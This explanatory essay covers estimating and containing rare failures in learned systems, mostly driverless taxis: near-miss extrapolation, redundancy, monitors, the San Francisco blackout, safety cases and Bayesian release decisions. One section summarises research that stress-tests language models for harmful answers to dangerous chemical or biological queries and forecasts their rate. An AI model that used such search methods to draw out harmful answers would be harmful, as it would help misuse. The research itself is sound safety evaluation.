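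### Near misses in place of crashes

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can be used to estimate the crash rate sooner. One measure of a near miss is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, where zero means a crash.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and logs 1,000 gaps under 1 second, 100 under 0.8 seconds and 10 under 0.6. The count falls tenfold each time the threshold drops by 0.2 seconds. If that pattern continues down to a gap of zero, which is a crash, the fleet would have 0.01 crashes per million miles, or one per 100 million miles.

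*Extreme value theory* gives a reason to expect such patterns. For a wide class of distributions, the values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves. The chance that a value exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here *y* is how far the gap falls below 1 second, so a crash means *y* = 1. The scale σ sets how quickly the curve falls, and the shape ξ determines how it bends. When ξ is zero, the curve follows the steady tenfold decline above. When ξ is positive, extreme values are more common than under that decline, and when ξ is negative, *y* has an upper limit.

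Small differences in the data matter enormously. If the first two counts stay at 1,000 and 100, the count under 0.6 seconds determines the forecast:

| Gaps under 0.6 seconds | ξ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.1 | no crashes, ever |
| 10 | 0 | one crash per 100 million miles |
| 15 | 0.1 | one crash per 4 million miles |

A count expected to be 10 could plausibly come out as 5 or 15 by chance. The threshold for near misses is also hard to choose, because a low one includes ordinary driving and a high one leaves too little data. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) addresses that choice, and *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the near-miss approach to simulated traffic.

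The extrapolation holds only if crashes are more extreme outcomes of the same process that produces the near misses. That is reasonable for a taxi that sometimes brakes a little late, since braking even later would cause a crash, but not for one that sometimes fails to see a crossing car at all. If that failure happens once per ten million miles and always causes a crash, the true crash rate is 11 times the forecast, but a million-mile log of near misses would probably contain no sign of it. The extrapolation also requires roads, weather and software to stay much the same.

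### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because a model that answers billions of queries can produce outputs that never appeared in testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model given a random string of tokens (words or pieces of words) would rank a particular token as its top choice for the next one. They used models with only one, two or four layers, small enough to check the estimates by brute force. To measure the probabilities directly, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of random text. They picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method had to estimate those probabilities with the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

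Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the token, did best. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations came next. It split each activation into two parts and recombined the parts from different runs, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for triggering inputs can be hopeless. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for example, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash's outputs as random.

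In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates before comparing the methods, using true probabilities that a developer wouldn't have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead adapted *multilevel splitting*, which keeps the trials that come closest to failing, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the trials, eight rounds reach an event with a probability of one in 100 million. Their version usually beat the activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate, and a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it for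 that reason. These experiments also used small models.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme value theory to full-sized Claude models. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refuses every time in a small test. They converted the probabilities to a scale on which the extremes should fall on a straight line, fitted a line through the ten highest and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful answer.

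For queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed so badly that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, and only for new queries from the same source. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and people trying to misuse a model will change their queries when the old ones fail.

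More recent methods move closer to models in use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers and repeatedly shift computing power to the unfinished ones that look likely to become harmful. They report better estimates than plain sampling on both small models and modern large ones. *Iterative Unalignment* estimates how often a model fails on a fixed prompt. Calculating a service's failure rate from that estimate also requires knowing how often users send such prompts, the same missing quantity as Opᵢ in a driving catalogue.

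### Checking a simulator against the road

The obvious way to check a simulator is to run the same car on the road and in simulation and compare the results. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points. The calculation gives only 83%, so the simulator fails. After engineers improve it, a new run produces 58 near misses in 2,000 (2.9%), and the simulator just passes.

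More simulated trips reduce random error, but they can't remove a bias in the simulator. In the example, the tester then runs 50,000 scenarios and estimates a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. That range applies only to the simulator, and the road rate could still be well outside it. Even if the two rates match, the failures can differ, such as late braking in the simulator and missed cyclists on the road, so testers should compare the kinds of failure too.

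The check is weakest for the rarest failures. If the true crash probability is one in 100 million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crashes, and a simulator in which crashes are impossible will match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues treat a failed check as good evidence against a simulator, but say that trusting one also requires evidence that its physics is sound and its developers built it carefully. They recommend repeating the comparison as road data accumulates after release. A company could make the check stricter by publishing its forecast of near misses and minor crashes before each release.

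These checks don't cover causes that the simulator leaves out. During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's cars froze partly because too many of them needed the same remote staff at once. A simulation of one taxi at a dark traffic light, with a helper who always answers, would probably have shown no problem. Engineers can now add a queue for help to the simulator, but not causes that nobody has thought of. Because a simulated crash rate applies only to the causes in the simulator, any report of that rate should list them.

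## Building a system that stays safe when the model fails

Testing and retraining leave some failures undiscovered, so engineers also design the rest of the car to keep a model's mistake from injuring anyone. Suppose the vision model in one of the thousand taxis misses a pedestrian at a junction. A lidar may still detect the person, or a separate program may detect that the planned path passes too close to something and brake. If the car detects that it can't interpret the scene reliably, it can stop and request help from a human. The company can also avoid the situation by keeping its taxis off that road or out of that weather. Every safeguard except this last one works only if some part of the system detects the problem and hasn't failed for the same reason as the model.

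### Two channels with a shared weakness

A *channel* is a complete path from sensor to decision. Suppose a taxi has a camera channel and a lidar channel, each of which misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and it brakes if either detects someone. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as heavy snow. The chance becomes

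0.05 × 1/10,000 + (0.95 × 1/10,000)² ≈ 1/200,000.

That is 500 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared 5%. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because it would fail in snow too. The two channels could share only one in every 10,000 failures if the system were to reach even one in 50 million.

Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed, as Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) explain in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. Directly showing a failure rate of at most one in 100 million takes about 300 million failure-free encounters. If the channels are independent, about 37,000 for each channel are enough, because each has to meet only the one-in-10,000 limit. But a test in which neither channel fails can't show what share of their failures they have in common.

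### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to make software failures independent by having different people write the same program and letting the versions vote, a technique called *N-version programming*. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

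Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that testing may remove individual slips but leave common misunderstandings.

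Redundancy still helped. An average single program failed about 700 times in a million tests. Three programs picked at random and voting together would have failed about 37 times, assuming any two wrong answers defeated the vote. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once, and the factor would have been several hundred.

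The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would hold for other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment still shows that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently.

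### Neural networks trained separately

Different neural networks find some of the same inputs difficult. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting parameters. Even among the most diverse classifiers, errors had a correlation of about 0.60. For rare failures, that would mean that when one network fails, the other also fails about 60% of the time. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands would then fail together about once in 17,000, so the second channel would prevent only about 40% of the first channel's failures.

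The experiments used small academic image sets, so the 0.60 figure may not apply to a car's vision system. Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but made each network worse. Giving them different views of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to match independent channels.

Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper. *Shared Item-Level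 Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared thousands of mixed teams of models on estimation questions, and none did significantly better than the best team made up of a single model.

However, *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) describes classifiers whose errors were almost uncorrelated. They were trained on separate data and separate features of the input, and their error correlations were around 0.01, on a scale where two identical classifiers with 60% accuracy would score 0.24. This suggests that giving channels different information works better than training them separately on the same kind of information, which is a good argument for combining cameras with lidar or radar. But all these studies measured fairly common errors, and channels that rarely fail together on ordinary inputs may still share the rare failures that matter most.

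The rule for combining the channels matters too. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, point out that no voting rule can recover an object that every detector missed. As detectors are added, fewer errors are common to all of them, but they disagree in more scenes. If each of a taxi's two channels falsely detects a pedestrian in one scene per 1,000, and the taxi brakes when either channel reports one, it will brake unnecessarily about once in 500 scenes. Requiring both channels to agree removes most of these false alarms, but the taxi then misses every pedestrian that either channel misses.

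### A simple monitor and its false alarms

Engineers can check the model with something much simpler than another model. A *monitor* compares each planned movement with a few rules, and if the plan breaks one, a basic *fallback controller* takes over and brakes. Engineers can specify and inspect the monitor using traditional methods. The monitor can also stay the same while the learned software changes, which is why Zhao and colleagues thought some test evidence might still apply after an update.

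The best-known rules for driving are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. One of them sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* is the taxi's speed and *w* the speed of the car in front. The taxi takes *t* seconds to respond and might accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It can then brake at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front might brake at up to *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

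Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The gap then has to be about 40 metres. If the taxi keeps that distance and the assumptions hold, it can't hit the car in front, however badly its learned planner behaves. But if worn tyres reduce *b* to 3, the safe gap is 59 metres, and a monitor that still requires 40 will approve an unsafe plan. A monitor that relies on the same perception model as the planner can catch planning errors, but it will approve a plan to drive into a car that the model hasn't detected.

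False alarms are the main cost. In this table, the planner makes an error that would injure someone every 10,000 miles, and one emergency stop in 1,000 causes an injury, for instance when another car hits the taxi from behind. (These numbers are invented.)

| Planner errors caught | Miles between false alarms | Miles per injury |
|---|---|---|
| None (no monitor) | – | 10,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 830,000 |
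| 99.9% | 100 | 98,000 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 10,000 |

The most sensitive of the three monitors catches almost every error but causes about as many injuries as it prevents. It would still look like the best one if a company reported only the share of errors caught.

Engineers cannot write a simple rule to determine whether a scene is too unlike the training data for the model to be trusted, so they may train a second model as a monitor. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of the planner's errors, the company must test it on about 300 errors, and it must catch them all. If the planner makes one error per 10,000 miles, collecting 300 takes three million miles, the same distance needed to show directly that uncaught errors occur at most once per million miles. A learned monitor therefore reduces the testing only if engineers can create errors artificially, and these may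 be easier to catch than real ones.

### Stopping and asking for help

A car's last resort is usually to stop, preferably out of the traffic. From 60 miles an hour, moderate braking takes about nine seconds and 120 metres, and reaching the side of the road may take longer. During that time the car still needs brakes, steering and some view of the road, and perhaps a second computer in case the first one has failed. Stopping can't help if nothing detects the failure, as when a taxi misses a half-hidden stop sign and drives on.

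Restricting the operating domain can prevent failures without having to detect each one. In the earlier example, the taxis misread 21 traffic lights per million during a winter in which a fifth of the driving was in snow. Keeping them off the road in snow would cut that rate to one per million, but it would also cut service by a fifth. Snow can also start mid-trip, and then every taxi in the city needs somewhere to stop at about the same time.

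Remote assistance can get a stopped car moving again. Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. At Waymo, fleet response agents answer questions from the driving software, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). For example, a car at a dark traffic light may send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait until someone answers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars. Remote staff can give wrong answers, as one did about a school bus, or be too busy to answer.

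### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, the cars requested confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked well in smaller outages.

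Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic lights began failing around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. (KQED reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops.)

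On a normal day, whether a car needs help has little to do with whether the helpers are overworked. If a car needs help at one traffic light in 10,000, and help comes late one time in 10,000, then a car gets stuck waiting at one light in 100 million. That calculation doesn't hold in a blackout, because hundreds of cars need help at once and their requests overload the helpers.

The thousand taxis show how quickly this can happen. Suppose they have 20 helpers who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Normally each taxi asks for help once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute across the fleet, and the helpers can cope. In a blackout, each taxi needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, but the helpers can only get to each one every 25 minutes, so it drives for five minutes and stands still for 20. At any moment about 800 taxis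 are blocking the streets. Keeping up would take at least 90 helpers.

The same power cut weakened other safeguards. Waymo's own facilities lost power, which led it to start recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks also failed, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. The hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 31 calls to it from the city's emergency dispatchers, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Stopped cars delayed fire crews and an ambulance, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move one of the cars to make room for more crews. The agency warns that its records probably miss many incidents, and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects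 from those of the power cut.

Koopman said this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). According to Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said the government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for such emergencies. More staff would help, but reducing the number of requests probably helps more. If each hypothetical taxi sent a request only once every 50 minutes, the original 20 helpers could keep up. Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often, and that a sudden rise in requests about dead signals triggers an alert.

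That fix is specific to blackouts, and other events can stop many cars at once. Gridlock on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In the December blackout, some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have to move the cars in a particular order, according to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Assistance that treats each car separately isn't designed for this. The city's transport agency wants regulators to require emergency plans that become more demanding as fleets grow. That seems right to me, because 50 cars stopping together can close a street even if one stopped car would be harmless.

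### When there is no safe way to stop

Stopping works for a car because a stationary car is usually less dangerous than a moving one. It works even better for trains. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and any disagreement between them turns the signals red. If each program fails once in 10,000 demands, and they rarely fail together, the trains stop about once in 5,000 demands. That is twice as often as one program would fail, but the usual result is a delay rather than a collision.

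An aircraft can't stop in flight, but some of its systems can be shut off safely. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that help it fly slowly. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew landed using backup procedures. The controls that keep an aircraft level, however, must keep working after a failure. When two channels disagree, the system can't tell from that alone which is wrong, so designers use at least three and let the majority decide, or add some other way to identify the faulty one. Channels that share a mistake can still outvote a correct one, and shutting these controls off would not make the aircraft safe.

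In medicine, a model can safely decline to answer in some cases but not in others. A model that reads routine scans can refer the unclear ones to a radiologist, which mainly takes extra time and money. When a patient has had a stroke, doctors may have to decide within minutes whether to give a drug that dissolves clots. The drug can cause fatal bleeding, but withholding it can leave the patient disabled, so the patient is still at risk if the model declines to answer. A second opinion can help only if it arrives in time and comes from a person or system that doesn't make the same mistakes.

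## Combining the evidence into a decision to release

A company that wants to run its thousand taxis without supervisors has several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone: some failure-free miles, a simulated crash rate that leaves out unknown causes, and a monitor that catches most of the errors its engineers have thought to create. Someone has to decide whether the combined evidence justifies carrying passengers, usually by using a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

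### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Each division comes with an argument that the larger claim is true if the smaller ones are. Dong and colleagues build such cases for underwater robots and other learned systems. They look for hazards by asking what would happen if each part of the design deviated from its intended behaviour. They then use fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of component failures, to work out how often each learned component can be allowed to fail.

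The main claim in this part of the taxis' safety argument is that on dry city streets, bad driving plans injure someone at most once per million miles. The argument is that a bad plan can hurt someone only if the planner makes a dangerous error (at most once per 10,000 miles) and the monitor misses it (at most 1 time in 100), which gives a rate of at most one injury per million miles.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
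|---|---|---|
| The planner makes at most one dangerous error per 10,000 miles | 30,000 test miles with no dangerous error | The test roads were easier than the service area |
| The monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous errors | It caught all 300 errors that engineers created | Real errors are harder to catch than created ones |
| The taxis drive only on dry city streets | Logs of every trip on which rain began | The rain sensor reacts too late |

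Writing the argument out exposes its weak points. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor catches 99% of the errors the planner actually makes, and scenes that cause planner errors may also cause the monitor to miss them. The first two claims each have 95% confidence, but this guarantees only 90% confidence that both are true. The fragment also leaves out injuries from unnecessary emergency stops, which need a separate claim.

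### Four standards

Four standards set out what a developer should examine, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026).

| Standard | Danger it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronics or software that malfunctions | A rating of each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, then specifications and tests of matching rigour |
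| ISO 21448 | Functions that work as designed but are not good enough | An argument that design, testing and measures during service avoid unreasonable risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses of AI components | Convincing safety claims for those components, extending the two standards above |
| UL 4600 | Anything that makes the autonomous product unsafe to deploy | Evidence for the safety claims, organised so that others can scrutinise it |

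Suppose a taxi hits a pedestrian. If a camera cable came loose, the accident falls under ISO 26262. If the camera worked but low sun hid the pedestrian, it falls under ISO 21448. If the model had seen too few wheelchair users in training, ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most specific guidance. A reviewer using UL 4600 would check that the company had considered all three causes before release.

### Where the law requires a safety case

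A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted international rules on 24 June 2026 that require a safety case for driverless cars, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules were not yet in force in October 2026. They require the car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, which is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The manufacturer must also show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the required safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that one of the drafting group's chairs said the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management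 and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

The version of the rules that most countries will apply, draft Regulation 185, appears likely to take effect in January 2027, later than the month or so that UN News expected. In a treaty notice, the United Nations (2026) recorded receiving the draft on 28 July and gave countries six months to block it. A UN official also expected January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. This version falls under a 1958 treaty that lets a manufacturer with approval in one member country sell the car in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 treaty, which doesn't require countries to recognize each other's approvals.

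In the United States, federal measures on safety cases have been voluntary. Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025) describes a proposed scheme in which companies that chose to apply would have to submit a safety case. NHTSA later asked for comments on the draft UN rules, including how they might relate to future domestic action. In July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance and opened a year-long comment period, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

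The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, under which authorities assess each driving system against technical specifications. According to the legal database Europalov, a 2026 amendment added specifications for automated valet parking, the first use for which the EU is lifting its limit on production numbers. Britain passed an Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* notes that the government still has to write the detailed regulations and guidance.

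### Putting a number on the case

A safety case mixes counted miles with judgements, such as how thoroughly engineers have checked the monitor. *Bayesian inference* can combine the two. The assessor gives each possible death rate a *prior* probability before the road test, then raises or lowers it based on the results. But nobody can justify a prior for every possible rate, and when a test produces few deaths or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the priors.

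*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief from the assessor, for example 90% confidence that driverless cars kill at most one person per billion miles. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proved a version for driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

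Let *T* be the prior probability that the death rate is at most *e*. The company wants to show that the rate is at most *p*, which is higher than *e*, and its cars have driven *n* miles without a death. A car with death rate *x* has a probability of (1 − *x*)ⁿ of producing that record. Confidence in the bound is then A/(A + B). Here A is the total, over all rates up to *p*, of each rate's prior probability multiplied by its chance of producing the record, and B is the same total for rates above *p*. The worst prior makes A as small as possible and B as large as possible:

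1. The share *T* must lie at or below *e*. Among those rates, *e* itself is the least likely to produce a clean record, so the worst prior puts the whole share there, and A = *T*(1 − *e*)ⁿ.
2. The remaining 1 − *T* lies above *e*. Any of it between *e* and *p* would add to A, so the worst prior puts it all above *p*. A clean record is most likely just above *p*, which gives B = (1 − *T*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

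The lowest possible confidence is therefore

*T*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / (*T*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *T*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

This agrees with the published theorem for a test without failures. If *T* = 0.9, *e* is one death per billion miles, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *n* is 100 million miles, then A = 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and B = 0.1 × 0.336 = 0.034. The confidence is therefore 96%.

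Most of that confidence was there before the test. The assessor started with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars met the goal. A clean record of 100 million miles is only 2.7 times as likely from cars that just meet the goal as from cars slightly worse than human drivers, so it raises the odds to about 24 to 1. With a weaker starting belief, the same miles achieve much less:

| Prior confidence *T* | Confidence after 100 million miles without a death | Miles without a death needed for 95% |
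|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | none |
| 0.9 | 96% | 75 million |
| 0.7 | 86% | 212 million |
| 0.5 | 73% | 297 million |
| 0.1 | 23% | 519 million |

In the top row, the assessor has assumed the conclusion, so the company needn't drive at all. When *T* is below about 0.56, the method requires more than the 275 million miles given by the zero-failure formula. Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread for a goal 100 times better than human drivers, from 69 million miles at *T* = 0.9 to 476 million at *T* = 0.1. They also note that no amount of failure-free driving can support a bound lower than *e*, because the partial belief allows all the remaining probability to lie just above it.

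### What could justify 90%?

Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as intended. This is hard to answer for driverless cars. Even if every earlier system had met its goal, it would take 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems meet their goals. Showing that just one system killed at most one person per billion miles would take three billion miles without a death. Waymo has driven less than a tenth of that, so there is no such track record.

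They also suggest relying on a simple monitor with no machine learning. That is more promising, but *T* describes the whole car, including perception errors that such a monitor can miss.

Dong and colleagues try to supply the missing evidence about the model itself. They divide its possible inputs into small regions, estimate how often the model errs in each, and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that region occur in use. This gives an assessor more than a general impression, but like importance sampling, it depends on knowing how common rare situations are.

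The rest depends on expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad recommend obtaining it with structured methods like those nuclear risk assessors have used. They say the evidence might not determine one correct value, and advise recalculating with every value that remains defensible. For the taxis, that could mean reporting a range from 73% to 96%. A value of 0.9 for a car ten times safer than human drivers looks hard to defend before the car has driven a great deal.

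### What a single failure does

If one person dies during the 100 million miles, the worst prior becomes one in which a good car almost never kills anyone, because a death from such a car would be very unlikely. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible death rate at one per 10¹⁵ miles. With that floor, confidence drops from 96% to about one in 400,000, and the cars would have to reach 1.56 billion miles without another death to regain 95%.

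The result depends heavily on the floor, the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. If the count includes deaths that other drivers cause, an assessor could reasonably say that no taxi can do better than one death per ten billion miles. Confidence would then fall to 20% and return to 95% at about 500 million miles. So an assessor with a very loose belief before the test may be unable to interpret the first death sensibly.

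Salako and Muhammad show that missing details in the records can have an even larger effect. They consider a monitor that either allows a plan or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, but a log may record only that it failed. Until a failure occurs, the monitor needs the same number of correct decisions with or without that detail.

After one failure, recording its type can make an unlimited difference to the assessor's confidence in the monitor. Suppose the assessor has assumed only that the monitor's total failure rate can't be below some tiny floor. A good monitor might then never miss a danger and fail only by intervening needlessly. If a detailed log shows one missed danger, the worst-case calculation rules out the good monitor, and no later record can restore any confidence. If the log omits the type of failure, the same assessor would calculate that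 confidence could recover. The less detailed log therefore gives the more optimistic result, even though both calculations assume the worst case.

Confidence can recover if the assessor justifies a separate floor for each type of failure, but in one example this takes about ten trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as in the calculation without types. A confidence of exactly zero after one mistake is probably due more to the looseness of the original belief than to the monitor. The practical advice is still sound. Companies should record the type of each failure, and an assessor who doesn't know the types should repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest result.

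Recording the type can be difficult because, when a monitor brakes and no accident follows, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume that the recorded types are correct. They also calculate failure rates per decision, without converting them into injuries per mile.

### Evidence that the developer chose

The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers are trying to show that the system is safe, so they may look for evidence that supports this and accept it too easily, a tendency called *confirmation bias*. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people preparing it had already assumed the aircraft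 was safe.

A developer can also mislead a regulator by submitting only the best of several honest results. A monitor that misses 1% of dangerous errors has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 errors in a test. If the developer builds 20 different sets of 300 errors and picks the best result, it has a 63% chance of presenting a perfect score.

Defenders of safety cases accept that this can happen and propose changes to how companies write and review them. *Assurance 2.0*, an approach Salako and Muhammad describe, requires the author to list *defeaters*, or reasons a claim might be false, and deal with each one. The last column of the taxi table is a short list of defeaters. Independent reviewers can add any that the company missed. If the company agreed the tests with the regulator beforehand and handed over every result, it could not submit only its best score.

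Conservative Bayesian inference gives the most sceptical reading of the evidence the assessor has, but it can't correct for evidence left out of the calculation, as the missing failure types show.

Another reply is that the alternatives are worse. A regulator could replace the safety case with a fixed set of pass/fail tests, but developers would tune their cars to those tests, and no practical set could cover every rare situation. The developer knows far more about the system than the regulator does, which is a good reason to make it write the case but not to let it judge the case. The UN rules require outside audits of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on how the cars perform after release. The reports matter most for this criticism because crashes on public roads are evidence that the developer didn't choose.

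### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the harm from a mistaken safety case by releasing its cars in stages. Each stage is small enough that even a pessimistic failure rate would cause tolerable harm, and a clean record in one stage justifies a larger next stage. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version by Bishop and colleagues, called *confidence bootstrapping*, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict safety over a limited period ahead instead of the system's whole life.

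A simple plan for expanding in stages can use the zero-failure formula, which puts the 95% upper bound on the injury rate at 3/*n* after *n* miles without an injury. If the next stage is as long as all the driving so far, that bound implies at most three expected injury crashes during the stage. A city that accepts this risk can let the total distance double at each stage, and a company that starts with 100,000 injury-free miles passes three million in five stages. If the city accepts only 0.3 expected crashes per stage, each stage can add only a tenth to the total, and the company needs 36 stages to get there. The plan also has to state in advance which failures will stop the expansion or send the cars back to an earlier stage.

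This arithmetic assumes that the failure rate stays the same from one stage to the next, but companies often expand by moving to new roads. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the conservative method to that situation. In its example, the second operating domain has fewer adverse scenarios than the first, and the car has completed 200 scenarios there without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the first domain raises the guaranteed confidence from 84% to about 90%. Beyond that, more scenarios from the first domain add little, because the prior beliefs limit how much they can help.

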